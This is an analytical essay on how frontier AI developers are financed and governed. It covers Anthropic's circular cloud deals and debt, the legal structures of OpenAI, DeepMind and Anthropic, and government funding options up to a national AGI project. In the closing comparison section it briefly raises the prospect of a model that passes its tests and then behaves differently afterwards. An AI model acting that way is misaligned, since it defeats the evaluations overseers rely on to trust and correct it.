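Critics call the deals between AI developers and cloud companies circular, because the cloud companies invest in a developer that then pays them for cloud services. Anthropic's main suppliers, for example, are also major investors in it.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Supplier's funding for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion in equipment leases | Up to $42 billion in convertible notes, and shares in November 2026 |
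| Google | About $121 billion | About $23 billion invested, $20 billion more promised |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | |
| Amazon | About $110 billion | About $18 billion invested, up to $15 billion more promised |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Shares in November 2026 |

Google and Amazon have together invested or promised to invest $76 billion in Anthropic, which has agreed to spend about $231 billion with them. Even if they invest the full amount, it would cover only a third of that spending, so Anthropic has to get most of the money from customers or other investors. Circular deals like these can make a cloud company's sales look healthier for a few years, because some of its revenue is money it invested in the customer.

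The more serious problem is that Anthropic depends on the three cloud companies for sales. They also sell Claude to their own customers, which brought in 48% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, up from 11% in 2023, and all three build or sell competing models. Anthropic warns in its filing that they can see its prices and could favour their own products. OpenAI has depended even more on one company, Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a commentator's analysis, puts OpenAI's costs at $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion, and calculates that close to half of those costs went to Microsoft.

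### Who loses if a developer cannot pay?

Some of the computers Anthropic uses are bought with money that another company borrows. On 26 October Broadcom announced a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone lend to a new company, which will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders sell the equipment, and if the sale brings in less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom pays them the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would owe $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion.

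Broadcom could owe at most about $43 billion. Its actual loss would depend on what used chips are worth in a slump, which is the arrangement's main weakness. The equipment contains tensor processing units, Google-designed chips that fewer companies can use than Nvidia's. Anthropic would also be most likely to default when other developers were cutting back, so the lenders would be selling the equipment when demand was weak. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School notes that supplier guarantees can protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system.

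Another agreement with Broadcom becomes more expensive when Anthropic does badly. Anthropic can pay its lease bills by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom at 9% interest. If its revenue misses agreed targets, the rate rises to 13%, and Broadcom may swap the notes for shares at 85% of the market price. On the full amount, annual interest would go from $3.8 billion to $5.5 billion just as sales were disappointing. (The same pressure bears on whether a developer could afford a pause for safety.)

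Revenue can fall much faster than these costs. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from customers who pay for what they use and can cut back within weeks, and two customers accounted for about a fifth of it. Reuters found that about 80% of the spending in the September draft was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity.

A fall in Anthropic's share price would do less immediate damage, because the company keeps the money it has raised. But it would make raising more money more expensive, and Anthropic warns that it may need to do so sooner than it had expected. Such a fall would not be unusual. The financial firm Truist studied 32 of the largest share offerings and found that shares in more than half the companies lost at least 50% at some point in their first year, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing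 largest IPO in history* (2026).

The companies that supply AI developers with computing power also have financing problems. Shares in the data-centre companies CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by more than 30% in October as investors worried about debt. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that Anthropic added a warning that partners might fail to raise the money for chips it had ordered. A developer can run short of compute even if its finances are sound.

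### Is there enough demand?

The best evidence that demand justifies the spending is that Anthropic's customers wanted more than it could supply in the third quarter. The company bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Revenue per dollar of compute also rose, from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, even though most of the compute went to research that earns nothing yet. Anthropic books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and keeps running out, so it has reason to book more.

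Those margins may not last. Parekh expects OpenAI to undercut Anthropic now that the margins are public, and both companies have already cut some prices. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, thinks Anthropic may return to profit for a quarter or two and then slip back into losses. Anthropic warns that margins could shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue it is meant to support. Capacity is scarce in 2026 but may not be in 2029, when several developers will have received what they are ordering now.

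OpenAI's autumn is the clearest warning that one disappointing model can stall a company's growth when its spending plan runs for years. Its annualised revenue was about the same at the end of November as in September and roughly 20% below its target, apparently because few customers took to its new model, GPT-6.2. The company cut its planned fundraising from at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It is in no immediate danger, since it has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*.

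A developer that leases computers for five years has to keep paying for them even if its business customers switch to a rival's model, which they can do fairly easily. It could therefore fail to earn enough to meet its commitments even if total demand for AI justifies most of the industry's spending. Rivals that are still growing may then take over the computers, in which case the lenders will recover most of their money, but nobody will take the computers if every developer has ordered too much.

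## Can a company's legal form protect safety from its investors?

Investors have put enormous sums into OpenAI and Anthropic but have little say over who runs either company. Investors' say depends on a company's legal form, which determines who chooses the directors, whose interests the directors must consider and who can sue them. The main AI developers have used five forms, sometimes in combination.

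| Form | Example | Who chooses the directors | What investors can receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | OpenAI, 2015–2019 | The existing directors | Nothing, because a charity has no owners |
| Capped-profit subsidiary | OpenAI, 2019–2025 | The parent charity | Profit up to a fixed multiple of their investment |
| Public benefit corporation | Anthropic; OpenAI since 2025 | Shareholders, unless the charter gives the power to someone else | Unlimited profit, which directors weigh against a public purpose |
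| Founder-controlled company | Meta | The founder, through extra votes | Unlimited profit |
| Division of a listed firm | Google DeepMind | Nobody; the parent's managers are in charge | A share of the parent's profit |

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and a purpose written into its charter. The law lets the directors decide how. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, and in a listed company they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by an AI model could not sue on this ground. The status therefore allows directors to put safety first but rarely forces them to. A company can also give up the status. Elon Musk's xAI started as a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and stopped being one in May 2024,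 but the public didn't know until CNBC reported it over a year later.

Founders can keep control of a company through shares that carry extra votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta and Evan Spiegel does at Snap, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Investors cannot force such a founder either to cut corners on safety or to take more care. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after resisting shareholders who had raised the subject for years.

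### OpenAI's charity dismisses its chief executive

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware charity that meant to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could pay investors a return, up to a cap. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion, and anything beyond the caps belonged to the charity. The charity's board controlled the subsidiary. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on that board.

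On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They had the legal power to do this without any investor's consent.

Three days later, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many had money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, D'Angelo, stayed on.

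The evidence is mixed on whether Altman's dismissal was a conflict between safety and profit. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust had caused it, not concerns about product safety or finances. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, which would be serious because the directors' job was to oversee safety. The board also hurt its own case by telling employees almost nothing about its reasons, and a better-prepared board might have kept to its decision.

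OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal authority to remove Altman but could not keep the company running without him, which shows fairly clearly the limits of charitable control. Microsoft did not need a vote to influence the outcome, because it could hire the staff and already supplied the computers.

### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The charity would receive shares but give up control. Investors wanted the caps on their returns removed, and SoftBank could halve a $40 billion funding round if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

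OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it was based. State attorneys general enforce the rule that a charity must keep using its assets for its stated purpose, so either could have gone to court to stop the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would keep control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

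The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove all the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group. The attorneys general required these directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on matters of safety and security. This is much stricter than the balancing of interests that Delaware law requires of other public benefit corporations. The Foundation's safety and security committee can require changes to a model or halt its release. The company must also give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

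The Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. If nothing else diluted the Foundation's stake, OpenAI's March 2026 funding round cut it to about 22%, worth about $190 billion. The Foundation has promised to give $25 billion, initially for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

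Whether the charity got a fair price depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps had limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the charity would have received nothing under the caps but would now receive $130 billion from its 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the charity would have received $4 trillion under the caps but would now receive $1.3 trillion. The two arrangements pay the charity the same amount if the total is about $1.35 trillion, ignoring the warrant and dilution. The charity now gets more from an ordinary success but less from an extraordinary one, which was the main reason for having caps.

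The new arrangement's main weakness is that the Foundation's directors mostly oversee themselves. In October 2025 seven of its eight directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the safety and security committee. The attorneys general gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who were not on the company's board, but two directors could still be outvoted by the rest.

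The terms may also change. A scholar interviewed by Fortune (2026) said he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the company's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price.

### DeepMind's failed attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google in 2014, but Google never disclosed the board's members. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had then negotiated for years for a separate legal structure. They considered a form that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021 and merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023.

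By the time of the talks, DeepMind's leaders had little leverage except the threat to leave. Google owned all the shares and had no reason to give away a laboratory it had bought. OpenAI's charity had more leverage in 2025 because it still held legal control and investors needed its consent.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with two further layers of control. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes five classes of shares.

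| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% on general matters, at one vote per share | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
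| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that individual investors could buy up to 20% of the shares in the November 2026 offering. These investors and the other Class A shareholders cannot win a general vote if the founders vote together against them.

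The founders decide by majority vote how to use the Class F share, with one vote each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If there is no majority, the share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. Together, the founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options, or roughly 13% of the shares outstanding. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out that they could give away 98% and still keep their say over the Class F share.

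Founder control of Anthropic ends when too few founders remain. If membership of the founders' company stays below three for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The process takes about 18 months in total. Founder control has no fixed end date, so three founders could keep it for decades. After it ends, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains.

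Anthropic added the founders' share late. It published seven drafts of its prospectus, and The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) notes that the first relied on the trust alone. Adding the share before the offering was legally safer than adding it afterward. Cloudflare's founders are defending a lawsuit in Delaware because they tried to strengthen their control seven years after their company went public.

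Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the older arrangement, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company, whose power over the board would grow until they chose a majority of it. The Tech Portal reports that they now choose four of the seven directors. One of the five trustee seats is vacant. The current trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, an original trustee who is known mainly for that work, left in 2024.

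### If the trust's directors want to delay a model

Suppose Anthropic has finished training a model, and the four directors chosen by the trust want three more months of safety tests. The other three directors, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, want to release it now, as do all seven founders.

The board votes four to three for the delay. Under Delaware law, the board directs the company's business, and the founders' 50.1% counts only when shareholders vote. Shareholders do not normally vote on model releases. Investors also cannot easily sue over the delay, because the company's public purpose is the responsible development of AI and it warned in its prospectus that its decisions may hurt the share price.

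If Dario Amodei refused to carry out the decision, the board could replace him as chief executive. The trust could not do so itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it chooses a majority of the directors.

The founders might then try to remove the four directors, but the Class F share lets them vote only on the other three seats, which their allies already hold. They could also try to change the charter to take away the trust's power. In Delaware, however, the board normally has to propose such a change before shareholders vote on it, and the four directors would refuse. The trust, as the only holder of Class T shares, would normally also have a separate vote on a change that reduced its rights.

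Under these rules, the four directors win and the model is delayed. But the prospectus's cover says only that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which implies exceptions. Mowshowitz concludes from the full text that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, this is probably one of the "limited matters" on which Class E shares vote, and the founders could win with enough support from employees.

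His summary doesn't specify what majority they would need, how long a vote would take, or whether it could directly reverse a board decision. The timing could matter because if replacing the directors took four months, a three-month delay would end before the founders could stop it, but they could cut short a year-long delay.

An earlier version of the trust had a similar exception for investors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance post written by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that a supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on AI Lab Watch, objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If employees and founders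 now hold the power to overrule the trust, outside investors have lost influence, but the people who hold that power still have a great deal of money in the company.

The founders also have advantages that don't depend on votes. They know the models far better than the outside directors do, and many employees might leave with them. Threatening to resign would be risky, though, because the 90-day clock would start if five of the seven left and thereby gave up their membership of the founders' company.

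The founders could instead want a delay that the trust's directors oppose. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day the shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and not to "bend to either business or political pressure". Under the board rules, four directors he did not choose could also overrule him on that.

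### Do these structures yield to capital?

OpenAI's history is the best evidence that a company's need for money can weaken its legal safeguards. It accepted capped profits in 2019 because donations could not pay for the computing it wanted, and dropped the caps in 2025 when investors made their funding conditional on it. DeepMind never got independence from Google, which funded it. In an older example, Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. When that board decided in 2021 to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory, Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling there.

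OpenAI's charitable status, however, gave two attorneys general the power to object to its original plan to end the charity's control. They obtained a rule that puts safety ahead of profit and a committee that can stop a release. An ordinary company could have restructured without asking them. Investors stayed, and OpenAI has since raised more money than ever.

Anthropic's decision in 2022 to hold back its first version of Claude is a weaker example. The company says it did this partly to avoid starting a race, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the race began anyway. The trust did not exist yet, so the decision is evidence of the founders' views at the time and provides very little evidence about the legal form.

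Investors seem willing to accept weak voting rights when they expect a company to grow quickly. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's public benefit status might lead some investors to discount its shares, but in November the company sold them above the expected price range. Lichtenberg cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

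However, a company can resist investors' demands more easily when funding is plentiful. OpenAI made its largest concessions when it needed money and investors could set conditions. Anthropic has not had to raise money from a weak position since the trust gained its board majority, and there is no public record of the trust's directors overruling the founders. Its structure should work well against shareholders who want a faster release, because they lack the votes. It offers much less protection if Anthropic cannot pay its bills without new investment. An investor can then demand a change to the charter in return for funding, and even directors who care about safety may prefer that to bankruptcy.

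The details of each arrangement matter more than its name. The attorneys general can go to court to enforce OpenAI's safeguards, but most of the people who supervise the company also help run it. Anthropic's trustees are separate from its board and have no financial stake, but no public official has a comparable agreement to enforce, and the company's founders and staff may be able to overrule the trustees. A developer could have an independent body choose its directors and need an outside authority's consent to weaken that body. Investors who wanted those protections could ask for them when negotiating a funding round.

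## What could governments fund, and should they build general AI themselves?

A government can influence how general AI develops without buying shares or negotiating for board seats. It can give researchers grants and computing time, guarantee loans for private data centres, share a laboratory with other countries, or build general AI itself. The more ambitious options give it more control, but they commit more public money to one plan and give more power to fewer people.

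### Grants and computing time

The most prominent American programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. In March 2026 the Department of Energy, which oversees it, offered $293 million to teams from national laboratories, universities and companies. Awards range from $500,000 to $750,000 for small projects and from $6 million to $15 million over three years for large ones (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*).

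By July the Department of Energy had chosen 278 Genesis Mission projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. In October the total was 297, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

Officials have compared Genesis to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, but most of its projects apply AI to a particular scientific problem. A team at MIT is looking for ways to separate rare earth elements, and one at Brookhaven National Laboratory is modelling particle accelerators. This work may be excellent science, but little of it is likely to make AI more general.

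The larger sums officials have announced are harder to interpret. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes contributions from more than 15 agencies, which include datasets and research facilities as well as awards. In October, 11 companies pledged another $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google.

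The cost of these pledges to the companies depends on how busy their computers are. Serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If it values its pledge at normal prices, it could supply $150 million of Claude for about $22 million. But if paying customers want the same computers, Anthropic gives up close to the full $150 million and has a strong incentive to serve the scientists last. The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives* reports that nobody has made clear how the companies will set the capacity aside.

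While expanding Genesis, the administration asked Congress to more than halve the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal sponsor of basic research outside medicine.

| | NSF budget ($ billion) | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted for 2026 | 8.75 | |
| Administration's request for 2027 | 3.96 | −55% |
| House committee's bill | 7.00 | −20% |
| Senate committee's draft | 8.83 | +1% |

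These figures come from *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the Stand Up for Science Foundation. The foundation campaigns against the cuts, but *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, from the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republicans, gives the same Senate total, rounded to $8.8 billion.

Both committees have rejected the request, but Congress has not passed a final budget. A stopgap law funds the agencies until 11 December, and Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA* reports that Congress still had to agree on overall spending levels as the deadline approached. If the final figure falls between those of the two committees, NSF will keep at least 80% of its budget, though it may not spend all of it. The Senate draft adds reporting requirements, partly because members of Congress worry that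 agencies have delayed, redirected or failed to spend approved funds.

Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, told Liu that Genesis is a useful addition to NSF but cannot replace it, because future advances in AI may also come from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists. The request would concentrate NSF's remaining money on AI, quantum technology and Genesis, and close the directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences, which supports research on human cognition. That would be risky for a sponsor interested in general AI, since important AI researchers can come from these fields. Geoffrey Hinton's first degree, for example, was in experimental psychology.

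American researchers had asked for something much larger. In 2019 the Computing Community Consortium, an NSF-funded group that proposes research directions, published a 20-year roadmap for AI. One of its priorities was "integrated intelligence", or combining separate abilities in one system. The roadmap proposed national research centres with a decade of funding, each with about 100 faculty members, 200 engineers and 500 students. NSF began to fund AI institutes in 2020, but each received about $20 million over five years, or $4 million a year. Even if all of that went to engineers, it would pay for 25 of the 200 at $160,000 each.

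In January 2023, a federal task force separately proposed a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics shared access to computers and data at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. NSF started a pilot a year later. At its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend that much on compute in about 24 days.

Other governments have focused more on hardware and industry. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025 for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Britain's Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, opened that July, and the British government plans to expand public research computing twentyfold by 2030. China set up a 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) state-backed fund in January 2025 to invest in AI companies. The city of Beijing also supports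 an institute, founded in 2020, whose stated goal is general AI. Its director favours approaches that need less data than language models.

The case for public money is strongest for research into ideas that companies are neglecting. The main objection to grants, that they are too small to train a leading model, matters less for this purpose. CIFAR's programme on neural networks, for example, cost very little. However, researchers can test some ideas properly only on a large computer, so they would need grants that include computing time.

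### Guaranteeing private loans

With a loan guarantee, a government promises to repay a company's lenders if the company cannot, so the lenders charge less interest. Suppose a developer wants to borrow $10 billion for a data centre, and a guarantee lowers its interest rate from 9% to 5%. The developer saves $400 million a year, and the government pays nothing unless the developer defaults. If the chance of default is 10% and selling the data centre would recover 40% of the debt, the expected cost to taxpayers is $600 million. The actual cost will be either nothing or $6 billion. A slump in demand for AI could cause many developers to default at once.

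The US Department of Energy has a mixed record with loans and loan guarantees to companies. It guaranteed $535 million for the solar manufacturer Solyndra in 2009, and the company went bankrupt two years later. It lent Tesla $465 million in 2010, and Tesla repaid the loan early. The government lost nearly all the money it had guaranteed for Solyndra but earned only interest from Tesla, with no share in its later growth. In November 2025 the department lent $1 billion to help restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy for its data centres.

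That month, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make chips cheaper to finance. After an outcry, she said OpenAI was not seeking a government "backstop", and Sam Altman said it neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for the industry.

The outcry was justified, because lenders who cannot lose money have little reason to check whether a data centre will pay for itself. When Broadcom guaranteed part of the debt on chips it supplied for Anthropic, it at least risked its own money on a deal it expected to profit from. A public guarantee would also speed up work that investors already fund eagerly, and might add to the race between developers. Public guarantees make more sense for power plants and transmission lines, because other customers can use them if an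 AI company fails.

### A CERN for AI

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for an international AI laboratory. Twelve European states founded it in 1954 to build machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Members pay in proportion to their national income and have one vote each on its council. Its founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

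The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed a similar laboratory for AI in the New York Times in July 2017. He thought university groups were too small for the hardest problems and companies were too interested in products such as targeted advertising. He suggested a common goal of teaching machines to read. He now looks wrong about companies, which went on to build models that read well enough for a great deal of paid work. But Marcus still doubts that these models understand what they read, and a public laboratory could test other approaches.

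Europe has discussed this idea more seriously than anyone else. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) refers to reports that the European Commission was considering proposals for €100 billion over five to seven years. In November 2025 the Commission launched a pilot called RAISE with €107 million, about a thousandth of that. RAISE connects existing research groups and has no central laboratory.

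Besides finding the money, a laboratory for general AI modelled on CERN would have to decide how much to publish. CERN can publish everything because nobody can turn a paper on the Higgs boson into a weapon, but anyone who obtained an unrestricted general model could use it for hacking. The laboratory would therefore have to either avoid the most dangerous research or keep it secret, and secrecy would remove much of what makes CERN attractive.

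Physicists also agreed on which machine they needed. CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, which started up in 2008. AI researchers disagree about how to build general AI, and hardware chosen at the start of a 14-year project would be obsolete by the end. Without a rule that reserves money for competing approaches, a large laboratory could repeat the Human Brain Project's mistake.

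### An allied partnership that begins with a pilot

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes that the US, its allies and private companies build general AI together, but commit money one stage at a time.

In the first stage, the governments would agree on funding and commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips, because other customers would already have ordered the current one. The partners would probably include Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European countries. The governments would then build a data centre in the US and train one leading model, assessing its risks before, during and after the training run. Any expansion would come in stages, much as it did with CERN's accelerators. If the pilot succeeded, the governments would decide whether to pay for a larger data centre and another model, and they would repeat that decision every year or two.

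The fourth stage is far more drastic. Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to it. Companies could join, build smaller models, or adapt the partnership's models for their own customers. In the last stage, the partners would share some evidence about their training runs with rivals such as China, as states do under arms control treaties.

Belfield ranks this plan against development by private companies and by a single country, where 1 is best.

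| Property | Private companies | One country | US-led alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Free of harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are his own judgments, and some of them depend on how much power the allies would have. He thinks an alliance would be safer and harder to misuse because several governments would have to discuss the evidence. But he expects the US to make the final decisions, while its partners could only raise concerns or leave. Threatening to leave would give them some influence, because Dutch and Taiwanese companies make equipment and chips that the US cannot easily replace. However, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on American military protection, so they would find it hard to leave over a safety test.

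His argument about cost has weakened since 2024. He expected training runs and data centres to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states, so sharing the cost would help. In 2026 four American companies alone planned capital spending of about $725 billion. Taking over the leading developers would also cost governments much more now, since Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion when it sold shares in November.

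The alliance would also need protection against foreign spies. Belfield writes that staff at many government sites may have to be citizens, disclose their finances and relationships, leave their phones outside and work in cramped, windowless rooms. He expects such rules to slow research and make recruitment harder. They would be especially damaging in AI, where many of the best researchers in the US were born abroad.

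One of his models is the F-35 fighter, which the US developed with eight partner countries while keeping control and putting its own access first. In 2019 the US removed Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air defence system, which shows that a partner can lose its place after years of investment.

A small version of allied funding already exists. Japan is the first international partner in the US Genesis Mission, and the two governments have each agreed to invest $500 million over five years, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ công bố danh mục 278 dự án đầu tiên*. Together that is $200 million a year, less than Anthropic spends on compute in two days. The partnership could still show whether the countries can share data and computers securely. A pilot is the best part of Belfield's plan because the partners could stop after it and still have a useful model and data centre. The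 move to a near-monopoly on advanced chips would be much harder to reverse, and a successful pilot would not show whether that move was wise.

### One national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission wanted long-term contracts for leading AI and cloud companies, and top priority for their supplies, so private companies would still have done much of the work.

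In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a stronger version, in which the government brings all work on AGI into a single project under its direct control. The government might not need to buy the companies, because the Defense Production Act lets the president direct the supply of essential materials and require firms to accept defence contracts. If the government's project took most of the advanced chips, nobody else in the US could train a leading model. Lawyers disagree about whether the president could do this without Congress or the courts.

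Supporters of a single project can point to two advantages. It could set one rule for when to pause, without the fear that a less careful American company would take the lead. The intelligence agencies could also help protect its models from theft by a foreign state, which companies may be unable to prevent on their own.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the US and China would be dangerous in three ways. The US might lose. Each side might fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, which could lead to war, especially if they had automated some military decisions. And both might neglect safety and lose control of their systems. They argue that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme could start such a race.

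### How good are the historical comparisons?

Advocates of large public projects often invoke the Manhattan Project, Apollo or CERN, but each differs from general AI in important ways.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | CERN | National project for general AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the science known? | Mostly | Yes | The machines are well understood, but not what they will find | Developers can make models more capable, but do not know how to guarantee control |
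| Secrecy | Extreme | Low | Very low | Probably high |
| Cost | $2 billion (over $30 billion today) | $26 billion (over $250 billion today) | About $1.5 billion a year | Probably hundreds of billions |
| Rivals | Germany, which was far behind | The Soviet Union | Other physics laboratories, mostly friendly | Companies and China |

Everyone could tell whether the Manhattan Project and Apollo had succeeded, because the bomb had to explode and the astronauts had to return from the Moon. But researchers still disagree about what counts as general AI. More seriously, a model could pass its tests and behave differently afterwards. Reliable control of very capable AI may also depend on discoveries that nobody can schedule, as the goals of the Strategic Computing program did in the 1980s.

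The Manhattan Project also shows the danger of overestimating rivals. By late 1944 Allied investigators had strong evidence that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb, but the work continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several other scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on exaggerated fears of German and Soviet progress. Scientists had accepted what they thought was a tiny risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere.

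The Manhattan Project's secrecy kept Congress and the vice president uninformed, as Belfield points out, but it did not keep out Soviet spies. The most important of them, Klaus Fuchs, was a German refugee who had become a British citizen. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the US. A general AI project would have more to hide, and its secrets would be easier to steal, because a thief could copy a finished model without building a factory.

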